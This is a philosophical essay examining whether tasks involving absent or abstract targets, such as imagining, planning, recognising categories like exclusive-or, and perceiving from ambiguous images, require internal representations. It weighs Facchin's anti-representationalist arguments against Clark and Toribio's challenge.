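The title of Nico Orlandi's 2020 chapter, *Representing as coordinating with absence*, ties representation to absence as closely as possible. Facchin cites the chapter for the point that theorists posit representations to explain cases where they can't appeal to signals from the environment. If representing is coordinating with what is absent, the person imagining the patch represents it. But then a robot that steers by its distance from a wall apparently represents that distance too, so absence can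 be at most part of the definition of representation. To exclude the robot, the definition would also have to require that the coordinating run through a particular sort of inner state.

Kiverstein and Rietveld offer the most developed answer on the other side. They start from affordances, the possibilities for action that the surroundings offer to someone with the relevant skills, as a chair offers sitting. Perceiving is skilled responsiveness to many affordances at once, and it readies the body to act on them. They test this idea on an example from the philosopher Lawrence Shapiro, who describes imagining his childhood house in New Jersey, down to the Jimi Hendrix poster on the bedroom wall. According to Kiverstein and Rietveld, Shapiro is pretending to do what he would do if he were looking at the poster, by re-enacting the states of readiness that the room used to produce in him. They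 quote the psychologist James Gibson's claim that a perceptual system attuned to its surroundings "can also operate without the constraint of the stimulus flux".

They consider the objection that the pretending needs an inner model, so that to imagine turning a block of wood, a person would have to turn a model of the block in their head. They reply that a model carries information because its states vary systematically with those of the thing modelled, and that a person's readiness to act can vary in the same way with the affordances in the landscape, without any model in the head.

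When Shapiro sits at a desk years later, the room is not there to contribute to the pattern, and Shapiro's own state of readiness distinguishes imagining the poster from imagining the bathroom. That state varies systematically with an absent thing and helps guide what Shapiro does. Kiverstein and Rietveld define representations as states that function as surrogates for things in their absence, and add that such states can be right or wrong. They also allow that a re-enacted experience may fail to resemble the original when Shapiro misremembers. The state of readiness therefore seems to meet their definition, so this reply appears to concede that Shapiro uses a representation.

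One candidate is that a person can work on a representation to get new answers. Pesonen, in *Rethinking mental representation through the epistemology of modeling*, emphasizes this ability in scientific models, which let researchers study a surrogate when the real system is too distant or too complex, or doesn't exist. Shapiro would be doing something similar if someone asked him whether a wardrobe would have fitted under the poster and he worked it out, having never thought about it before. Replaying an old experience wouldn't be enough. Kiverstein and Rietveld say little about this more inventive use of imagination. They compare it to play, in which people explore new possibilities, and leave the details to future work.

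Van Rooij, Bongers and Haselager's *A non-representational approach to imagined action* (2002) presents a much narrower account, along with an experiment. Participants held a series of progressively longer or shorter rods and judged whether they could reach a distant object with each one. They had to imagine the reach rather than carry it out. The paper explains their judgements by "basins of attraction", which one can picture as two valleys in a landscape, one for yes and one for no. The judgement is like a ball that settles in one of the valleys, and the length of the rod tilts the landscape.

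A simple landscape of this kind has the height

V(x) = kx − x²/2 + x⁴/4

where positive values of x mean yes, negative values mean no, and k falls as the rod gets longer. When k lies between about −0.38 and 0.38 there are two valleys, and outside that range there is only one. If the rods get longer, the ball stays in the no valley until that valley disappears. If they get shorter, it stays in the yes valley for as long as it can. For rods of middling length the answer therefore depends on which rods came before, although the rod itself is the same.

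The participants' judgements agreed with a more elaborate model, an extension of one that Tuller, Case, Ding and Kelso published in 1994. The model explains how a judgement about a possible action can shift with the rod and with the history of earlier trials. It does not explain how people imagine a reach at all, and the task is easy for the anti-representationalist because the rod is in the participant's hand throughout. The agreement also does not rule out representations, since a dynamical model can itself be representational, as the lamp-following robot was.

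### Plans that outlast their circumstances

Schlosser thinks the debate has concentrated on the wrong cases. He grants, for the sake of argument, that single acts of thinking about absent or abstract things need no representations. But he argues that making plans and carrying them out later is a different ability from thinking now about the future, because a plan has to govern what the person does in the future. Suppose someone decides in January to take a beach holiday in April. The decision has to last for months, through circumstances unrelated to beaches, and to organise decisions not yet made about places, dates and transport.

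Schlosser doesn't claim that a non-representational explanation is impossible. He argues that representations provide the only plausible explanation at present, and tries to show it by going through the alternatives:

- Affordances are features of the present situation, and a plan often keeps a person on course whatever the present situation offers.
- Re-enactment would have to mean repeating the original deliberation, but someone who gets up early to catch a plane doesn't need to go over the reasons for the trip again.
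- Habits can't explain novel plans. Hardly anyone has a habit of taking master's degrees.
- Skills that people first learn with others and later exercise in their heads, such as counting, must leave some state in the person, and the question of what kind of state it is comes straight back.

A dynamical account might treat an intention as an attractor, a state that a system tends to settle into. Schlosser replies that if the attractor belongs to the person and the surroundings together, it won't survive the change of surroundings between January and April. If it belongs to the person alone, and has sub-goals that the person can fill in later, he thinks it is a representation in a strong sense.

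The weakest part of Schlosser's argument is his treatment of dispositions. He concedes that a simple intention, such as inviting a friend to dinner on next seeing her, may be only a disposition to say certain words when she appears. He denies that the April holiday could be like this, because the plan is too vague to specify any particular action. But a person can also have dispositions to plan, such as a disposition to look up flights on a free evening or to notice an advertisement for an island. Enough of these, especially with help from a calendar, might do much of what he thinks the intention does.

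Such a collection of dispositions has trouble explaining how people respond to surprises. If the airline goes bankrupt in March, the traveller may look for a train, pick a closer beach or ask for different dates, all of which serve the same aim. Listing a separate disposition for each possible mishap would be hopeless, and a single state that combines the aim with whatever the person has just learned is a much simpler explanation. The corridor robot, by contrast, only has to stay in one of two conditions until it turns. Planning is a better case for representations because the persisting state has to guide many different responses to new information, and the length of the delay matters less than Schlosser's emphasis on the future suggests.

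Kiverstein and Rietveld's own planning example is a person who has to catch the 17.30 train home for dinner from a station across town. The person looks at a watch, leaves the office, locks the door and takes the usual route to the station. They describe these as nested activities, with the longer ones constraining the shorter ones, and each coupled to something in the surroundings. This describes a routine journey well, and it explains why the traveller needn't keep the whole plan in mind. It doesn't explain why this person leaves for the station after looking at the watch, while a colleague who looks at the same watch stays at the next desk. Years of habit could explain the difference on an ordinary day, but they can't explain it on the day the person first decides to take a later train and go to a concert.

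Schlosser also uses planning to argue against a popular compromise, on which plans are representations but skilled activities like playing the piano are not. He says that plans start and guide skilled activities, so an explanation of the playing must include representations. This doesn't seem to follow, because a decision to play a waltz may explain why someone is playing it, while a separate explanation without representations covers how their fingers find the keys.

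The most recent attempt to extend non-representational explanation to such cases is Matej Kohár's *The Scaling-Up Problem from a Mechanistic Point of View* (2025). The "scaling-up problem" is another name for Clark and Toribio's challenge, and Facchin lists Kohár's answer as one that relies on non-representational mechanisms. A mechanistic explanation of the corridor case would identify the part whose state differs after a left and a right light, and show how the light sets that state and how the state affects the motors at the junction. It would not have to mention what the part is about. A mechanistic explanation of plans would also have to cover sub-goals and changes of course.

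A complete description of a mechanism wouldn't settle whether it uses a stand-in. An engineer could describe every circuit in a car's navigation system without mentioning roads, even though the device contains a map. That description wouldn't explain why the same circuits can guide the driver home from a street the car has never visited. The obvious explanation is that the circuits' states correspond to the layout of the roads. To show that planning needs no stand-in, a mechanistic account would therefore have to explain why the traveller succeeds when a flight is cancelled as well as it explains the ordinary trip, without relying on any such correspondence.

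## Whether recognizing abstract categories requires an inner code

An agent gets plenty of signals from an abstract target, unlike an absent one, but these signals share no physical feature, just as those from the Pope's belongings don't. Clark and Toribio conclude that the agent has to change its input by treating unlike inputs as alike, which they call compression, and similar inputs as different, which they call dilation. Someone reading English compresses when they treat "A" and "a" as the same letter, and dilates when they treat "O" and "Q" as different letters, although these differ by only one short stroke.

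After compression, later processing can use the common inner state and ignore the raw signals. For example, someone who recognizes that a word begins with the letter A can look it up in a dictionary regardless of how the A was written. Clark and Toribio call the inner state a representation, and take the category to be its content, because the state corresponds to the category and no single feature of the raw signals does.

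### Exclusive-or

The smallest task that calls for both compression and dilation is exclusive-or. It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and the answer should be 1 when exactly one input is 1. Many staircase lamps with a switch at the top and bottom work this way. In *Learning Internal Representations* (1986), David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams gave exclusive-or as a classic example of a problem that networks without hidden units cannot solve. The input patterns that overlap least need the same answer. The patterns (0,1) and (1,0) differ in both places but both need a 1, while (0,1) and (1,1) differ in only one place but need different answers.

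The proof takes a few lines. Connect an output unit directly to the two inputs. It multiplies them by weights w₁ and w₂, adds a constant b (the "bias"), and answers 1 if the total is above zero and 0 otherwise. To get all four cases right, it needs

- b ≤ 0, for the input (0,0)
- w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0, for (1,1)
- w₁ + b > 0, for (1,0)
- w₂ + b > 0, for (0,1)

Adding the first two lines gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0, and adding the last two gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. These contradict each other, so no values of w₁, w₂ and b will work. Such a unit can get at most three of the four cases right, for instance by answering 1 whenever at least one input is 1.

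A hidden layer of two units solves the problem. Let both hidden units follow the common rule that replaces negative totals with zero, and give them the totals

h₁ = x₁ + x₂

h₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 1

All the weights into the hidden layer are 1, and the second hidden unit has a bias of −1. The output is h₁ − 2h₂.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0,1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
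| (1,0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1,1) | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The inputs (0,1) and (1,0) receive the same hidden code. The first hidden unit counts how many inputs are on, and nothing in the layer records which one it was. The layer compresses the straight-line distance between these two inputs from about 1.41 to 0, and dilates the distance between (0,1) and (1,1) from 1 to about 1.41.

But exclusive-or doesn't require this particular code. The hidden layer could instead copy the two inputs and add a third unit, h₃, with the total x₁ + x₂ − 1. The output x₁ + x₂ − 2h₃ is then correct in all four cases, although each of the four inputs has its own hidden code. The network treats (0,1) and (1,0) alike only at the output. Clark's remark that it is "very hard to see" how a system could reason about an abstract property without a common inner state is therefore too strong for a system that only has to give one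 answer. If many later processes use the category, computing it separately for each would be wasteful, so a common code is likely in a complicated agent, though not necessary.

Whether a network needs a hidden layer to compute exclusive-or depends on its inputs and the kind of units it uses. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams point out that a network with no hidden units could solve the problem if it had a third input, equal to 1 whenever the first two are both 1. Weights of 1, 1 and −2 would work. A single unit that turns on only when its total input is between 0.5 and 1.5 could also compute exclusive-or from the original two inputs, with both weights set to 1.

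Whether a category is abstract depends on the agent's sensors and components as well as on the category. Sometimes an animal's body filters out irrelevant signals. To find a mate, female crickets must pick out the males' song from the other sounds around them. Facchin describes the cricket, and a robot that Barbara Webb modelled on it in 1994, as deaf to everything else, because the shape of the body lets only the relevant signal through.

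### Regularities that appear only after recoding

Clark later tried to say more exactly what makes some categories hard. In *Trading spaces*, Clark and Thornton (1997) distinguish type-1 problems, where a learner can find the regularities in the data as given, from type-2 problems, where the regularities become statistically visible only after some systematic recoding.

In exclusive-or, if the four combinations of x₁ and x₂ are equally common, knowing either input alone gives only an even chance of guessing the answer. Once the inputs are recoded as the number of 1s, the answer is 1 exactly when that number is 1. If the task were instead to detect whether at least one input is 1, the raw data would already help a great deal, since x₁ = 1 would settle the answer.

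Type-2 problems are hard to learn because a learner can't try all of the infinitely many possible recodings. Resemblance to past examples can even mislead. In a version of exclusive-or with four inputs, the answer is 1 if an odd number of them are on. Each of the sixteen patterns has four close neighbours, which differ from it in one place and all need the opposite answer. A learner that has seen fifteen patterns and judges the last one by its neighbours will get it wrong. Clark and Thornton propose that learners reuse the recodings they acquired on simpler problems, so that a type-2 problem can become a type-1 problem at the next stage.

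Several commentators disputed the distinction when it appeared. Chater (1997), in *What is the type-1/type-2 distinction?*, objected that it is not well defined, because many functions that no computer could compute count as learnable under both headings, while the trivial task of copying the input counts as learnable under neither. Gaskell (1997), in *Type-2 problems are difficult to learn, but generalize well (in general)*, was more sympathetic, finding the distinction of limited use for predicting how well a learner handles new cases but more useful as a measure of how complex the regularities in the training examples are.

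Chater's objection is serious for anyone who wants to sort all problems into two classes. The argument about representation needs only the comparative claim that some categories need more recoding than others, for a given set of inputs and a given kind of learner. That claim still gives "complex and unruly" a clearer meaning than it had in 1994. But it doesn't establish that the recoded states represent anything, which is the step Degenaar and Myin attack.

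### Many causes with one effect

Besides ABSENT, Degenaar and Myin reject ABSTRACT, the thesis that dealing with abstract things requires representation. Their main objection is that many different causes often produce the same effect without the effect representing them. A small piece of iron moves if someone pushes it, blows on it or holds a magnet near it. These causes have little in common physically, yet nobody thinks the movement represents them. Facchin takes a similar example from Ramsey. The firing rate of a car's spark plugs responds to various positions of the pedals and to the cruise control, so it is sensitive to an abstract condition in Clark and Toribio's sense, but it does not represent that condition.

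The selectivity of the exclusive-or code doesn't show that the code is a representation. The code is more selective than the iron, which moves under any sufficient force, because switching on a second input changes the code even though the first input is still on. But the staircase lamp is just as selective. It lights when exactly one switch is up, and an electrician can explain this by tracing the wires, without claiming that anything in the wall represents the number of raised switches.

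A state might count as a representation when it is useful because it corresponds to something. A spark ignites the fuel because it is hot, whatever the pedals are doing. In many older cars, the rev counter on the dashboard also counted the electrical pulses that fired the spark plugs. These pulses were useful to the rev counter because their rate matched the engine's speed, not because the spark was hot, and if a fault added extra pulses, the dial gave a wrong reading. It is much more natural to say that the pulses represented something for the rev counter than for the fuel.

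The hidden code in the small exclusive-or network is used only to set the output, and calling it a representation adds little to the arithmetic. Now suppose the network is part of a larger system whose other parts use the same code to choose movements, sound an alarm or learn what happens next. If one of these parts learns from experience with (0,1) to sound the alarm, it will also sound it for (1,0) without further training, because the code is identical for both inputs. The weights explain why the two responses are the same. To explain why the response to (1,0) is also correct, we have to add that the two inputs share something that matters to the task, and that the code corresponds to it.

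This is roughly the test that Ramsey calls for in *Representation Reconsidered*. According to a review of the book, he holds that we can almost always treat a system as representational but never strictly have to, so the useful question is when we learn something nontrivial by doing so. We learn nothing by treating the piece of iron this way, but treating a code that many processes share as representational may explain why success in one case carries over to another.

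This would not trouble Degenaar and Myin. They allow that the wider role of a process might make it representational, but say that this is a different argument from ABSTRACT. They seem to be right, because the condition doesn't mention unruly inputs. The speed of an engine is a simple quantity, but the pulses behind the rev counter still meet the condition.

Their second objection is that the abstract case looks much like the simple one. In the simple case, an agent responds directly to a physical stimulus. In the abstract case, varied stimuli produce a common inner state, and the agent's later processes respond to that state just as they would to a simple stimulus. If the first response needs no representation, they see no reason why the second should.

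One answer is that the agent is dealing with the Pope's belongings and not with its own inner state, so the two may not match. A good forgery of the papal ring may produce the inner state, and the agent will then treat the forgery as the Pope's. But this kind of error also occurs with simple properties, as the faulty rev counter shows. Abstractness does establish that a direct link from sensor to response, like the one that steers a plant towards the sun, will not be enough with ordinary sensors and components. Something has to rework the signals, and a further argument must show that the result represents the category.

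### Rocks, mines and the missing hidden layer

Facchin argues that even the need to rework the signals is often exaggerated, citing two papers that Paul Gorman and Terrence Sejnowski published in 1988. They trained networks to distinguish the sonar echo of a metal cylinder, which stood in for a mine, from the echo of a roughly cylindrical rock. Facchin counts the task as representation-hungry because no obvious signature in the sound separates the two. Yet Facchin writes that a network with no hidden layer can do it "with a high degree of accuracy". Representations in a network are patterns of activity in its hidden layers, so this network has none. (Facchin also denies that its weights are representations, but that is a separate dispute.) The signal must therefore contain enough information for the task.

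*Sonar, Mines vs. Rocks*, the documentation that accompanies the data, describes 208 echoes recorded from many angles, 111 from the cylinder and 97 from rocks. Each echo was a list of 60 numbers giving the energy in different frequency bands. Gorman and Sejnowski trained networks with 0, 2, 3, 6, 12 or 24 hidden units and tested them on echoes they had not used in training.

They did this in two ways. First they divided the echoes at random into thirteen groups of sixteen, trained on twelve groups and tested on the remaining one, until every group had served as the test. Some of these divisions gave poor results, presumably because the test group contained echoes from angles that were rare in training. So they also made a single division into two halves of 104, balanced so that each half had a fair share of the different kinds of echo. The average accuracy on the test echoes was:

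| Hidden units | Random groups (%) | Balanced halves (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.1 | 73.1 |
| 2 | 81.9 | 85.7 |
| 3 | 82.0 | 87.6 |
| 6 | 83.5 | 89.3 |
| 12 | 84.7 | 90.4 |
| 24 | 84.5 | 89.2 |

The network without hidden units had certainly learned something, since always answering "mine" would have been right about 53 percent of the time. But "a high degree of accuracy" is a generous description of its performance. A simple method that gives each new echo the label of the most similar known echo scored 82.7 percent. Three trained people scored between 88 and 97 percent, although they may have heard information missing from the 60 numbers.

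The gap is clearest in the balanced test, where twelve hidden units cut the error rate from 26.9 to 9.6 percent, and just two removed nearly half of the errors. In the random test the improvement was smaller, from 22.9 to 15.3 percent, and the results varied a good deal between groups. Hidden units also helped with the echoes used for training. In the balanced test, networks without them got 79.3 percent of those right, against 99.8 percent with twelve. A better training method might have narrowed the gap, so the figures don't prove that this task required a hidden layer in the way the exclusive-or proof does for exclusive-or.

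These results weaken Facchin's example. A network without hidden units can also get 75 percent of exclusive-or cases right without having solved exclusive-or. In Clark and Thornton's terms, the sonar task seems to mix the two types of problem. A weighted sum of the 60 numbers gives the right answer about three times in four, and much of the remaining success came from networks that could recode the numbers first.

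Facchin is right that the signal contains the information. The hidden units can't have supplied any, since every network received the same 60 numbers about each echo. But Clark and Toribio can accept this. They argued that abstract targets are difficult because the information arrives in a form the agent cannot use directly, and a hidden layer changes that form. Facchin's argument would need a network that performs as well without recoding as with it, but Gorman and Sejnowski's results suggest that recoding improves performance.

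The absence of a hidden layer also matters less than it appears to, because it depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. If a ship's computer used the network's output to decide whether to change course, the "mine" unit would be an intermediate state of a larger system, and later processes would rely on its correspondence with mines. Although nothing inside the small network would have changed, there would be a fairly good case for calling the unit a representation by the standard the rev counter suggests.

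### Whether robots have already met the challenge

Facchin's last argument is that robots which steer around obstacles had already met the challenge. For the sake of argument, Facchin accepts that abstract targets are as difficult as Clark and Toribio suppose. The argument relies on the standard view that images on the retina are ambiguous. A round image may come from a ball, from a ball twice as wide at twice the distance, or from a suitably placed cone or egg. Representationalists say much the same about movement, because many different movements can achieve one result. Facchin concludes that representationalists must, by their own standards, admit that their opponents met the challenge "trivially".

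Anyone who holds both that all perception is abstract and that the robots managed without representations must therefore give up one of the two claims. Clark and Toribio can easily avoid this choice because they place tasks on a continuum according to how much reworking the input needs, and they can say that steering around a wall needs very little.

The argument also has a gap, because Brooks's robot and a person looking at a ball perform different tasks. The image on a retina is ambiguous about an object's size and shape, but the robot didn't need either to avoid obstacles. Its sonar measured distance, and it moved away from whatever was close, whether a ball or a filing cabinet. Nearness is a simple property for a robot with sonar, just as exclusive-or is a simple problem for a network that receives the right third input. The robot's success therefore doesn't explain how a person sees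 the ball's size and shape.

Facchin's better example is a set of robots that Stefano Nolfi described in 2002. The robots had to distinguish objects that produced largely overlapping signals, so responding directly to a single reading would often have been wrong. They succeeded by moving, which changed the signals they received. Their movements performed part of the transformation that a hidden layer performs in the exclusive-or network, but outside the robots' controllers. This is good evidence that an agent can sometimes handle an abstract category without an inner code for it. The strategy works only when the agent can act on the object or look at it from another position. The sonar networks could do neither, because they received one fixed list of numbers for each echo.

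## The poverty-of-the-stimulus argument in perception and action

With absent and abstract targets alike, the signals that reach an agent don't settle by themselves what it should do. Many psychologists think this is the normal condition of perception and action, even when the object is in plain view. They rely on a form of the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument, which is best known from Noam Chomsky's claim that children hear too little speech to learn grammar from it alone. In its general form the argument has four steps:

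1. The input available to a system is compatible with several different responses.
2. The system nevertheless reliably gives the right one.
3. So the system must supply what the input leaves out.
4. What the system supplies is represented inside it.

Step 3 follows only if step 1 includes all of the input. Step 4 needs a separate argument, because a system can supply something without representing it.

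A learner can have a built-in bias without representing it. Suppose a learner sees that an input of 1 goes with an output of 2, and an input of 2 with an output of 4. The rules y = 2x and y = 2x + (x − 1)(x − 2) both fit these examples, but for an input of 3 the first gives 6 and the second gives 8. A learner that can only fit straight lines will answer 6. The examples don't determine that answer, so the learner must contribute something. Its contribution is a limit on which rules it can fit, and no state inside it stands for the claim that the world is full of straight lines.

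A system's input can be poor while it is learning or later, while it is acting. Someone who has lived in a house for years has had plenty of time to learn where the stairs are, but during a power cut they can see almost nothing and need stored information to find them. By contrast, a beginner at a card game may have watched only one round but have every card face up on the table. Poor input during learning provides evidence about the biases a system starts with, while poor input during action provides evidence about the information it has kept. In an artificial neural network, the biases come mostly from the design and the training procedure, and the information kept from training is in the weights.

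### One image, many scenes

Consider a ball of radius r whose centre is at distance d from the eye. The angle α between the line of sight to its centre and the line to its edge is given by

sin α = r/d

A ball of radius 2r at distance 2d has the same ratio of radius to distance as a ball of radius r at distance d, so it casts the same image on the retina. Similarly, the sun is about 400 times as wide as the moon and about 400 times as far away, so they look about the same size, and nobody can tell by looking which is bigger. Yet people seldom mistake a football on a lawn for a giant ball further away, even though both could cast the same image.

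The standard explanation goes back to the nineteenth-century physicist Hermann von Helmholtz, who proposed that the visual system makes unconscious inferences from the image, using assumptions about what the world is usually like. Orlandi (2011) traces this idea in *Embedded seeing-as* through the work of David Marr, Irvin Rock and Stephen Palmer, who all studied vision as a kind of information processing. In Marr and Ellen Hildreth's 1980 theory, coarse and fine filters mark the places in an image where brightness changes sharply. An edge, a shadow or a patch of paint could cause such a change. When the marks from different filters coincide in position and orientation, the system treats them as having a single physical cause. Marr and Hildreth called this the spatial coincidence assumption.

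More recent theories express the assumptions as probabilities. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a hypothesis h about the scene, given an image e, is proportional to P(e|h) × P(h). The likelihood, P(e|h), measures how well the hypothesis predicts the image. The prior, P(h), is the probability of the hypothesis before the image arrives.

A drawing of a grey disc that is light at the top and dark at the bottom could show a bump lit from above or a hollow lit from below, but people usually see a bump. If light comes from above nine times in ten, and bumps and hollows are equally common, then the prior probability of a bump lit from above is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and that of a hollow lit from below is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The image is equally likely under both, so the probability of a bump is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.05), or 90 percent. If the drawing is turned upside down, the same calculation gives a 90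 percent probability of a hollow, and people then tend to see a hollow.

A much cruder device would give the same answers if it were wired to report a bump whenever a disc is lighter at the top and a hollow whenever it is lighter at the bottom, even though it contained no probabilities. So the Bayesian calculation identifies the best response in a world lit mostly from above, but it does not show whether anything in the visual system represents where the light comes from.

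### Gibson's richer stimulus

The psychologist James Gibson rejected the first step of the argument, at least for ordinary seeing. A single still image is ambiguous, but people don't rely on just one to see. *Beyond the grand illusion* (2012) describes seeing as exploring the surroundings over time. On that view, the input includes a second look, or a look from one step to the left.

Suppose there is a small ball two metres away and another, twice as wide, four metres away. Their images are the same size. When the viewer moves one metre towards them, the image of the near ball becomes about twice as wide, while that of the far ball grows by only a third. In general, if a step of length s multiplies the width of a small object's image by k, the object was at a distance of

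ks/(k − 1)

The viewer needs some measure of the step to work out the distance, but other useful quantities don't require one. If someone approaches an object head-on at a steady speed, the angular width of its image divided by the rate at which that width grows is roughly the time left until they collide, whatever the object's size.

The surroundings help too. On a floor of equal tiles, a ball as wide as a tile covers about one tile's width wherever it stands, because the images of ball and tile shrink together. An object on level ground whose top just reaches the horizon is as tall as the viewer's eye height. Gibson lists similar cases in his notes *outline of present evidence for a stimulus information theory*, such as a steady increase in texture density, which specifies a receding surface. Another note, *On the Concept of the “Visual Angle” in an Optic Array*, contrasts the familiar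 law that an object's visual angle depends on its distance with the laws governing the whole pattern of light around an observer, which still needed working out. The sun and moon are hard to judge because they stand on no floor and a step towards them makes no visible difference.

Gibson was right that the usual statement of the problem leaves out much of the input, but this extra information is also ambiguous. Stage designers can make a shallow set look deep by painting floor tiles that get smaller towards the back. Tiles are a good guide to size only because most real floors have an even texture, and a visual system that uses them has to be suited to that fact in some way. The information Gibson adds therefore makes the gap between input and response much smaller but doesn't quite close it.

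### Relying on a regularity without representing it

Orlandi thinks the visual system can be suited to such facts without representing them, and compares it to an optical fire alarm. Inside the alarm, a beam of light passes to one side of a sensor. When smoke enters, it scatters some of the light onto the sensor, which sets off the bell. The alarm is useful because smoke scatters light and usually comes from a fire, but it would be odd to claim that the alarm contains information about the causes of smoke. According to Orlandi, vision relies in the same way on the fact that sharp changes in brightness usually come from edges.

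Orlandi accepts that the end product of vision, such as the experience of an edge or a ball, is a representation. The disagreement is about the background assumptions and the early visual states that come before it.

Orlandi also argues, in *Bayesian Perception Is Ecological Perception*, that priors contribute less to perception than Bayesian theorists suppose. If the image were compatible with endless possible scenes, the visual system would need to narrow them down before it could compare bumps with hollows. A general prior about overhead light can't do this, and something also has to select the prior about bumps rather than one about, say, faces. Only the incoming signal seems able to do these things. Orlandi then asks why a signal that can reduce endless possibilities to two could not reduce them to one.

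The first part of this is persuasive, but the last step isn't. In the example of the disc, a bump and a hollow would produce the same image, so nothing in the image favours the bump. Orlandi can reply that such images more often come from bumps in our world. That may be true of many scenes taken together, but the image of one disc doesn't contain this fact. Evolution or experience must have left the visual system in a condition that fits it. (Orlandi notes that vision scientists disagree about which priors are innate and which are learned.) So the third step of the argument stands, and the dispute is about whether the condition is a representation or just wiring.

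Experiments in which people's priors change are the best evidence against the wiring view. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Innocent Eye*, a review of Orlandi's 2014 book, cites two. In 2004 Wendy Adams, Erich Graf and Marc Ernst exposed people to altered lighting, which shifted the direction their visual systems treated light as coming from. In 2007 Ernst exposed people to objects whose brightness and stiffness were correlated, which they normally aren't, and stiffer objects came to look brighter. Orlandi explains these changes by saying that experience rewired the visual system. The reviewer finds this uninformative because it doesn't explain why a particular history produces a particular change, whereas a theory on which people update their priors does.

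Change alone doesn't establish representation, since a lasting effect, such as sunburn, need not represent its cause. It matters more whether one change affects many responses coherently. Adams, Graf and Ernst found that the shift carried over to a different task from the one in which people acquired it. If a single inner state tracks the usual direction of light, and several kinds of judgement depend on it, then describing that state as a representation of the direction explains why the judgements shift together. If each judgement had separate wiring, their shifting together would be a coincidence. This is a good reason to accept step 4 for this prior, but the evidence comes from how people adapt, not from the ambiguity of the image.

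The same separation appears in *Recognizing why vision is inferential* (2022), which defends unconscious inference by appealing to our ability to recognise an object that never looks exactly the same twice, rather than to ambiguous images. A person who recognises their own chipped mug from a new angle must have kept something from earlier encounters with it. Evolution cannot have built in knowledge of that particular mug, so recognising it is much harder to explain without stored information, although the form of that information is still an open question.

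### Signals that arrive too late

Action raises a similar problem, because the goal doesn't determine which of many possible movements to make. Feedback also arrives late. "We effectively live in the past," wrote the movement scientists David Franklin and Daniel Wolpert in a passage that Facchin quotes. If a hand moves at two metres a second and feedback about its position takes a tenth of a second to arrive, the hand has moved 20 centimetres by then.

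Most theories of motor control address this problem by positing a forward model, a mechanism that predicts the sensory feedback from a movement. In the traditional version, which Facchin describes in *Predictive processing and anti-representationalism*, one part of the system turns a goal into a command to the muscles and sends a copy of the command to the forward model. The system can use the prediction to correct the movement before the real feedback arrives, and to filter out the part of the feedback that it predicted.

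A system can sometimes compensate for a late signal without making a prediction. A lift can stop level with a floor because its builder set the brakes to come on two metres early, which works without any estimate of the lift's current position as long as the speed and load stay much the same. But people reach from many postures, with empty hands and with full shopping bags, so a fixed allowance would often be wrong. An estimate that takes account of each new command could work in all these cases. It would be a representation by Haugeland's conditions, because it would guide the arm in place of a signal that has not arrived and would take different values for different positions. Facchin disputes this for predictive systems, arguing that the structures involved amount to a practical mastery of how movement changes sensation.

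Facchin also uses the delay to argue that robots have already met the challenge posed by absent targets. If feedback arrives too late to guide movement, a moving body counts as an absent target, so every robot that moves successfully without representations has dealt with one. But how much a delay matters depends on the speed of the movement. A robot that moves slowly across a room can wait for its next sonar reading because little will have changed in the meantime, so its success doesn't explain how a person catches a ball.

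### Information from elsewhere

Facchin's main objection concerns absence and abstractness in general. A task requires an inner stand-in only if the target sends no usable signal and nothing else in the surroundings supplies the needed information. The informational unavailability presupposition is the assumption that when a target is absent or abstract, the rest of the environment generally doesn't supply that information. Facchin thinks the challenge depends on this presupposition and that the presupposition is false.

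In the leading counterexample, Benedetta lands at Malpensa Airport on her first visit to Milan and wants to see the cathedral, about 60 kilometres away. She has no mental map of the city, but signs lead to the airport station, a train goes to Milan, and the yellow metro line stops at Duomo, beside the cathedral. If she needed more information, she could check a phone or a wall map, or ask a stranger. She therefore reaches an absent target by using information that is present at each stage of the journey.

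Expert bartenders set out differently shaped glasses in the order customers requested the drinks, so they don't have to keep the sequence in their heads. Several species of wasp leave a chemical mark at sites they visit and later use it to tell that they have been there. Facchin adds sudoku players who pencil possible numbers into the cells, cooks who keep washed mushrooms apart from unwashed ones, and jumping spiders that scan a scene from several positions before choosing a route to their prey. The sonar network without a hidden layer and robots that keep a cue in their position are further examples.

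The wasps are the clearest case. An earlier visit leaves a chemical trace at the site, and a fixed response to that chemical is enough to keep the wasp from searching there again. An observer who inferred from this behaviour that the wasp remembers each site would be wrong. Facchin has therefore shown that we cannot safely infer a stand-in inside the agent from the absence of the target.

It doesn't follow that the challenge fails. Clark and Toribio were opposing the general claim that cognition never needs internal representations, so they need only some tasks at which people succeed without finding the information around them, even if the information is available in most representation-hungry tasks. Facchin replies that if the presupposition isn't generally true, representation-hungry tasks no longer differ from the tasks that simple robots perform, so anti-representationalists may generalise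 from the robots. But this treats all representation-hungry tasks as one group. The ones in which outside help is available may well resemble the robots' tasks, while the others still don't. A lifelong resident who walks to the cathedral in thick fog, with no legible signs along the way, is a better test than Benedetta.

### What the signs leave out

Benedetta's journey also depends on more than the signs. Hundreds of passengers at Malpensa see the same signs and go to different places, and someone who can't read, or doesn't know that "Duomo" means the cathedral, would get little from them. The signs can't account for these differences. Each traveller must supply a destination and an ability to use written directions. A traveller could write the destination on a slip of paper, but would still have to know what the slip was for. Similarly, a row of glasses preserves the order of the drinks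 only for a bartender who knows which drink goes in which glass.

Facchin replies that this objection raises a different question. The presupposition is about whether the environment makes information available, and public signs do, since that seems to be their purpose. How Benedetta interprets them is a question about inner mechanisms, which someone who only wants to defuse the challenge doesn't have to answer. Facchin adds that selecting the right signal needn't involve representation, since a cricket's body does some of the selecting.

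The reply defends a narrow claim, but it has a weakness. Information can be available in the sense that it is present in the surroundings, or in the stronger sense that a particular agent can use it. The signs at Malpensa make the route to the cathedral available to a pigeon only in the first sense. A poverty argument concerns the second, because its purpose is to explain the agent's success. The ability to read might still turn out to be a set of trained responses that involve no stand-ins, but the signs alone can't establish that, and Facchin doesn't claim that they do.

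### Dreams and unaided recall

Some cognition, such as dreaming, gets no help from the surroundings at the time. Facchin concedes that dreaming looks extremely resistant to explanation without representations, but replies that such cases are exceptional. People mostly think while they are active, in places full of useful information, so a few detached episodes can't justify a presupposition about cognition in general.

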